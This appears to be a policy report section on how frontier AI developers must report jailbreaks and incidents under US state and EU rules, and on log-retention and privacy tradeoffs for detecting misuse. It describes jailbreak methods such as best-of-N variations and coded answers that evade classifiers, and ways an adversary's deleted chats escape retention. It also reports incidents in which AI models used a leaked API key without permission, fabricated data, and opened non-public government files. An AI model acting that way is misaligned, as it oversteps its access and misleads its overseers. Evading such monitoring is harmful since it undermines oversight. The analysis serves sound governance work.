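| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a company's reasonable suspicion that its model caused the disruption is enough to start the two-day reporting deadline. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025, MLex (2025) reported.

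Article 73 of the act creates a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that article expressly excludes the Article 55 duty, so companies can't rely on the guidance to decide which failures of a general-purpose model to report.

### A universal jailbreak with no known victims

Suppose a researcher tells a developer on Monday about a universal jailbreak that makes its best model answer nearly any question about growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer confirms the jailbreak that day and deploys a working patch on Thursday. It searches its records and finds no sign that anyone else used the technique.

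This is one of the most serious failures a hosted model can have, but none of the three state laws would clearly require a report. Nobody has stolen the parameters, lost control of the model or suffered any harm. The category for deceptive models doesn't fit well either, because in a jailbreak a person deceives the model.

A cautious lawyer might still hesitate if the jailbreak made the model answer in a code that the classifiers couldn't recognise, because one could describe this as the model using deception to evade monitoring. But the model would be following a user's instructions, and the definition seems aimed at models that deceive their developers without being told to. The 24-hour rule doesn't help settle the question, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

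The European duty probably doesn't apply either, since the jailbreak had none of the results that define a serious incident. The main doubt is whether it counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach", which the Code requires companies to report within five days. A jailbreak gets past a security measure, but it doesn't give anyone access to the company's computers or the model's parameters. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered, so a company might report the jailbreak as a precaution.

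The AI Office might also learn of the jailbreak from the company's report on the model's risks and safeguards. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies give the office such a report for each model and must update it if something materially undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. A universal weapons jailbreak could do that, but the company makes the first judgement and might decide that its case still held after a three-day patch.

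Small changes to the example show how much the duty depends on harm:

| What happens after the jailbreak | State laws | European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appears to have used it | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Police arrest a user before he can attack | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| An attack meant to kill hundreds injures ten people | Arguable | Report within 15 days |
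| An attack kills 60 people | Report | Report within 10 days |
| A hacker directs the model step by step and causes $2 billion in damage | Probably no report | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the damage |

It is arguable whether the attack that injures ten people must be reported, because it posed a catastrophic risk but caused less than catastrophic harm. A regulator could say that the risk had partly materialised, while the company could answer that it materialises only when the harm passes the 50-person threshold.

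The hacking case falls outside the definition, even though $2 billion is twice the threshold for property damage. The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and this hacker supervised every step. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would be hard to classify, because the AI did most of the work while people made a few important decisions.

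Legislators had reasons to base the definitions on harm. Death and injury are easier to establish than the severity of a jailbreak, and a narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable. But the definition works poorly for weapons, because a novice who gets a model's help may need months to prepare an attack. The jailbreak becomes reportable only after the attack has caused harm, which is too late for the report to help officials prevent it.

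State laws are stricter than the industry's severity scales about help that other AI models also give. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak scores zero if other widely available models can give the same help. The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes public information only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't argue that its model created no catastrophic risk just because a competitor's model gives the same information.

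### Other ways the jailbreak could reach officials

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and California can fine it for not following it. New York will be able to do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will require a framework from 2028. If a company promised in its framework to report every universal weapons jailbreak, the state could enforce that promise, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave it out.

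The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that contained the RAISE amendments, also lets the new office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this power to require reports of serious near misses without new legislation.

Employees can report more than their employers are required to. In California, staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt, and the company can't punish them for it. An engineer who thought the Thursday patch was inadequate might therefore be able to report a jailbreak that the company doesn't legally have to report.

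### Voluntary reports

In June 2026, after the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response with them for testing. A government tester could check the Thursday patch against variations of the jailbreak the developer hadn't tried.

The promise would probably cover the example, but Anthropic set no deadline and didn't define "significant". It could fix both by tying the promise to its severity scale, for instance by notifying officials within a day of provisionally rating a jailbreak high or critical.

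Anthropic also promised to take part in a clearinghouse of several government agencies, set up under section 2(d) of the executive order of 2 June 2026. The company calls it a "cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse", which suggests that it is meant for reports of software flaws that a jailbroken model finds, and perhaps of jailbreaks that help hackers, but is less suited to reports of biology jailbreaks.

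Companies can warn each other faster than a government report would reach them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If the Monday jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model, a warning that afternoon could let both companies start on a patch before the day ended. Companies outside the Forum might not be warned, even though their models could have the same weakness.

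OpenAI's September 2026 reporting framework covers misalignment, a different problem in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that any employee can flag a possible incident for investigation. OpenAI plans to publish some incidents before it has finished investigating or fixing them, if this would help other researchers. It also wants serious incidents to reach the US government eventually, through mechanisms it considers appropriate.

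That week OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. In one, a model found an exposed API key in a public repository and used it without permission, then made up data when it couldn't get the figures it wanted. No user had tricked the model into doing this. OpenAI didn't design the framework for jailbreaks, but it also covers failures of existing safety measures, so a jailbreak might qualify if it revealed a wider fault.

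Security, legal and responsible disclosure requirements take priority over early publication when a serious incident affects someone outside the company. This is reasonable if it means warning the victim before telling the public, but it would be a poor reason to delay warning the victim.

### The Medicare delay

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files without authorisation in an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The case shows how long a government can wait to hear about a failure that affects it, but it isn't evidence about how quickly OpenAI patches jailbreaks, because nobody had jailbroken the agent.

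OpenAI told the government about the event 72 to 101 days after it occurred, depending on which day in June that was. The company took at least a month to discover what had happened and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after discovery, and most of the wait probably came before OpenAI discovered the incident. With a 72-hour deadline, the government would have heard about it by 3 September at the latest, and possibly in early August. A 15-day deadline would have made no difference if OpenAI learned of the incident in the last few days of August.

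The American state laws would probably not have required a report even if the files had belonged to an American agency, because opening files without permission causes no death or injury and an agent can do it without deceiving its developer. Reporting deadlines written for catastrophes therefore also do not cover smaller failures that the affected government would want to know about.

### Reporting before the facts are complete

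On Monday afternoon, the developer in the example doesn't know who else has used the jailbreak, how much the answers would help a novice or whether the patch will work, so an early report may turn out to be wrong. But all three states accept amended reports, and the European Code requires regular updates. A developer could write the Illinois report within hours, because it must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

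Waiting can also make a report less useful. Under California's 15-day limit, a report about a jailbreak discovered on Monday and patched on Thursday could arrive 12 days after the patch. Officials could still learn from it, but they couldn't help test the patch before release or warn other companies while the jailbreak still worked.

Too many early reports could overwhelm a small government office. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for a single model, and a separate notice for each would be nearly useless. A developer could instead report the jailbreaks as one weakness, with a count of the variations that worked. Limiting the reporting duty to jailbreaks that could contribute to mass casualties would further reduce the number of reports.

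A leaked report could do more harm than a wrong one if it contained the working prompt. The developer in the example might have to send copies to two agencies in Illinois, one each in California and New York, and the AI Office in Brussels. The three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but a hacker or a careless employee could still leak them. The developer can leave the prompt out of these copies and describe only the subject, the affected products, the provisional severity and the state of the patch. It could give the prompt to one specialised body, such as CAISI, that needs it to test the patch.

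Companies also fear that officials will overreact, and the Fable 5 suspension gave them good reason to. But the government acted after learning of that jailbreak from a source other than Anthropic. A developer that reports first can include its own tests of what other models can do, which may help officials respond proportionately. The developer can't be sure they will, especially while governments publish no criteria for restricting a model.

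Legal protection would make early reports less risky for companies. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The state laws include no similar assurance. American aviation offers stronger protection. Pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them.

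A similar rule for AI could require developers to send a short notice within 72 hours of confirming a universal jailbreak that enables help with weapons of mass destruction, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A developer could not be penalized based on the notice itself, but could be for hiding a jailbreak or lying about it. For jailbreaks that enable hacking, 72 hours may be too long, since an AI agent has completed AISI's hardest attack exercise in less than a day. The developer would then have to send a first warning the same day, probably before it had a patch.

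## Which logs are kept, for how long, and at what cost to privacy?

A regulator that hears about a universal jailbreak will want to know who else used it and what they got from it. The developer can answer only if it still has the conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI normally delete business customers' API inputs within 30 days, and under some contracts they don't store them at all. The logs also contain medical questions, source code and company secrets from people who have done nothing wrong, so keeping them longer helps investigators but reduces those people's privacy.

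### What each task needs

An investigator needs different records for different tasks. Prompts and outputs are the text of a conversation. Account data, such as an email address, payment card or API key, shows whose conversation it was. Classifier scores are the numbers or labels that automated safeguards assigned to the text.

| Task | Prompts and outputs | Account data | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
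| Reproduce the attack | Essential, including earlier messages and files | Only settings and exemptions | Show which safeguard missed it |
| Find who else used it | Essential for a reliable search | Essential | Can narrow the search |
| Measure what they obtained | Outputs are essential | Links one person's conversations | Little use |
| Train the patch | Essential | Unnecessary | Help engineers choose examples |
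| Preserve evidence | Essential | Essential | Show what the developer knew, and when |

Training a patch intrudes least on users' privacy, because a few examples are enough and engineers can remove the names first. Finding other users of the same jailbreak intrudes most, because the developer would probably run a new classifier over everybody's stored conversations and must be able to link each match to an account. A search for the exact wording would miss rewritten versions of the jailbreak.

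### The published periods

The retention periods for Claude below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (as of July 2026) and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (as of June). The last row comes from OpenAI's developer documentation as of early November.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
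| Claude business apps | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| OpenAI API (abuse-monitoring logs) | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Up to 30 days, in the same logs |

Some OpenAI features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Qualifying business customers can choose how long OpenAI keeps their data, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

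On Claude's consumer plans, an adversary has some control over how long Anthropic keeps their chats. If they delete each chat as soon as it ends, Anthropic has about 30 days to find it, unless a classifier has flagged it. Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training on them, but an adversary can turn that setting off.

Some of these periods used to be longer. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to keep data from at least some products for 90 days. It also committed the company to keeping safety scores from all products for seven years, apparently whether or not a classifier had flagged the conversation.

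### A campaign that lasts 60 days

Suppose an adversary finds a private jailbreak and uses it in ten API conversations a day for 60 days. If the developer discovers the campaign on the last day, a 30-day log will hold only the most recent 300 of the 600 conversations.

The developer can still copy the jailbreak from the surviving half of the log and patch it immediately. But it can't tell when the exposure window opened, because the jailbreak was already working in the oldest conversation it has. It also doesn't know what the adversary learned in the first month, which makes the later questions harder to interpret. If a second person used the jailbreak only during the first three weeks, the log would contain no record of it.

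The log keeps shrinking until somebody suspends deletion. Anthropic took ten days to investigate the espionage campaign it discovered in 2025. If a developer spent ten days investigating this case without suspending deletion, it would lose another 100 conversations.

Keeping flagged conversations for two years fills part of the gap. If an offline detector flags 20% of the campaign, about 60 of the first 300 conversations are kept. The detector has an 89% chance of flagging at least one of the ten conversations from the first day, so the developer can probably date the start exactly.

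But a good jailbreak may also evade the offline detector. If the detector flags only 1% of the campaign, the developer keeps about three of the first 300 conversations. If it flags none, the developer loses the conversations it needed but still keeps many innocent people's conversations for two years.

| What the developer keeps | Conversations left on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Everything for 7 days | 70 |
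| Everything for 30 days | 300 |
| Everything for 30 days and the flagged 1% for 2 years | 303 |
| Everything for 30 days and the flagged 20% for 2 years | 360 |
| Everything for 90 days | 600 |

A developer can reduce this loss by rescanning its log whenever it improves its detector. If a new version on day 45 recognised the jailbreak, the log would still hold records from days 16 to 45. The developer would lose only the first 15 days of records and would discover the campaign 15 days sooner.

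A thirty-day log retention period easily covers a cyberattack that an AI agent finishes in hours, but it can be too short for a weapons project, which Anthropic expected to take weeks or months.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Customers need the developer's approval for zero data retention, which means the developer stores neither prompts nor answers. Google has also set conditions for offering this in its Gemini services, according to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*.

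Real-time classifiers still check this traffic and can block an answer. Anthropic keeps the classifier results and reserves the right to store prompts and outputs if needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for a person to review.

After notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep the conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them.

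"Zero" isn't quite literal even without these exceptions. OpenAI may keep an encrypted form of a prompt's intermediate calculations on its computers for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work. According to a separate OpenAI help page, its audit logs also still record events such as changes to users and API keys, but they don't contain prompts or answers.

If a jailbreak gets past the classifiers in this traffic, the developer has only an account name, some usage figures and the classifiers' low scores. It might notice that the account sent thousands of requests overnight, but it can't reproduce the attack, find out what the user obtained or search other zero-retention customers' traffic for the same technique. The misuse exception helps only once the developer suspects something, because the developer can't recover text it has already discarded.

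The customer may have kept its own copies of the logs. A bank whose API key was stolen has good reason to share them with the developer, but a customer carrying out the attack has no reason to.

### New rules for the most capable models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, on 9 June 2026. It considered them too dangerous to offer with zero data retention, so it required 30 days' retention for all business use, including on cloud partners' platforms.

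Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Someone reading the whole series would recognise the attack at once, but a classifier that judges each prompt separately has no record of the others.

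Many business customers disliked the rule. One commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* objected that a programming agent's traffic amounts to a company's entire codebase. The commenter also distrusted Anthropic's promise to delete data after 30 days in "almost all cases", because the exceptions had no time limit.

OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). In the version for zero-retention customers, the text stays on computers the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert and decide whether to share any text.

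About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic runs the automated monitoring, and alerts go directly to the customer's staff. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, so it must have started work before OpenAI's announcement.

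Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications, so its strict rule lasted less than three months for some of them. According to the late-November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this temporary option includes Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list on 9 November. It excludes the Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards. Anthropic can withdraw the option if someone misuses a model.

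Both systems should catch some campaigns that checks on individual requests would miss. They help less with remediation afterwards, because the developer needs the customer's permission to read the text it would use to reproduce an attack and train a patch. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero data retention moves the burden of forensic work to the customer. He adds that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record and that OpenAI hasn't claimed it is.

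Customers may also delete the logs too soon. The Stack reports that customers using Anthropic's system can apply their own retention policies. If a customer kept logs for only seven days, 530 of the 600 conversations in the example would be deleted before anyone looked at them.

These arrangements are for businesses. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. A bank can prevent OpenAI's staff from reading its business plans, but a person who asks ChatGPT about an illness on a paid personal plan doesn't get that protection.

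### The privacy case for deleting

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not set a fixed retention period for AI logs. Under its storage-limitation principle, a company may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. A developer must therefore decide what each kind of record is for and justify how long it keeps them.

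Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* cites the company's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for detecting violations of its terms. Enforcing its own terms is part of a company's business, so this interest is legally safer to rely on than the general interest in fighting crime that the EU's Court of Justice rejected in the Meta case. Anthropic must still weigh it against its users' rights.

The 60-day example is a reasonable argument for keeping some text longer than 30 days, but a weak one for keeping everything for two years, because few campaigns are likely to last that long and nearly all the extra conversations would be harmless. Keeping safety scores for seven years needs a separate justification, which Anthropic's retention pages don't include.

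A longer log also makes a breach worse. The earlier monitoring example had 10 million conversations a day, so a thief who copied a 30-day log would get 300 million conversations, and one who copied a two-year log would get 7.3 billion. If the developer kept only flagged conversations for two years, the thief would get about 7.3 million.

That smaller collection would be unusually sensitive. Nearly all of it would be innocent, including virologists' unpublished research and people's descriptions of violent thoughts. It would also contain working jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced, so the developer would have to guard it almost as carefully as the model.

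Many users want companies to delete their data. OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests in 2024 and granted 739,248 of them at least in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026).

### When a court overrides the deletion policy

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its journalism to train AI models. In 2025, at the request of the Times and other news organisations, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that the order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon long-standing privacy norms. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection because OpenAI's user agreement allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings.

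The GDPR lets a company process data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. An American court order doesn't qualify, so OpenAI needed another legal basis for keeping chats that Europeans had deleted.

TechRound reported that OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an order Wang signed on 9 October. Chats OpenAI had already saved stayed available for the case. The company also had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged, according to a report quoted by Willison (2025).

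On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to search the logs and hand over only conversations that involved the news organisations' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein also rejected OpenAI's argument that releasing the full set would invade users' privacy.

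In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she postponed a decision on penalties against the company.

The news organisations asked for sanctions in July. They accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI deleted billions of outputs after they sued, and that it already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations.

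Moreno (2026) reported on 14 August in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. By 2 November, the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

None of this litigation concerns jailbreaks, but a safety log could end up in court in the same way. A developer that promises to use its logs only for safety can't guarantee that a judge will respect that limit. Anonymising the text protects people only partly, because they often describe themselves, their relatives and their employers in what they type. Deleting the text before a lawsuit begins does protect them, but a developer that deletes records afterwards risks being accused of destroying evidence. It therefore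 needs a fixed deletion schedule and a record of every exception.

### What the compromises lose

Anthropic and OpenAI already combine short retention with longer holds for some flagged conversations. A developer could make such holds more useful by applying them to the whole account. In the 60-day example, suppose the detector flags only 1% of the campaign's conversations. It would still have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the first 300. If that flag stopped deletion for the whole account, the developer would keep all the campaign's conversations.

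However, a single false alarm would also place an innocent user's account on hold. In the monitoring example, this would happen to about 300,000 harmless accounts every month. Requiring three flags would spare nearly all of them except those of specialists, but it would lower the chance of keeping the logs of the full campaign to 58%. Under either rule, the developer should lift the hold once a reviewer clears the account.

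A random sample is the only one of these methods that preserves some early text when the detector misses the jailbreak completely. Under one of its arrangements for business customers, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content. A 1% sample kept for two years would save about three of the first 300 conversations. If there were 10 million conversations a day, it would also save 100,000 mostly harmless ones daily.

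Storing scores without text exposes much less about each user. Suppose the campaign's conversations consistently scored 30 out of 100, while the customer's ordinary ones scored about 2. The developer could find that pattern in the surviving text, then use older scores to estimate when the campaign began. But the developer can't use scores alone to learn what the adversary obtained, get training examples for a patch or recheck the conversation with a better detector. Keeping only scores can also be unfair to the user, because a label such as "possible biological weapons" may remain on record for years after the developer has deleted the text that would explain it.

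Restricting who can read logs reduces the privacy risk from the developer's own employees. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it retains under its Covered Models policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These controls make snooping easier to detect, but they don't shorten the retention period, and a court can still demand the text. Having too few reviewers would also slow an urgent investigation.

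Encryption with keys that only the customer holds offers stronger protection, because the developer can't reveal text that it can't read. But the developer then depends on the customer's cooperation in an emergency. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges for such systems in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

Developers can also study conversations in groups. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* help pages include an article on Clio, its tool for analyzing usage patterns while protecting user data. Clio uses a language model to summarize conversations and group similar ones, so staff can read about common topics without opening individual chats. Such a tool has to hide very small groups to protect privacy.

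Suppose the tool reports only groups of at least 100 accounts. If a jailbreak spread on a forum, staff might notice a new group of unusually similar requests within a day. But they would not see the lone adversary with 600 conversations, and if they lowered the threshold enough to find him, the tool would no longer protect anyone's privacy.
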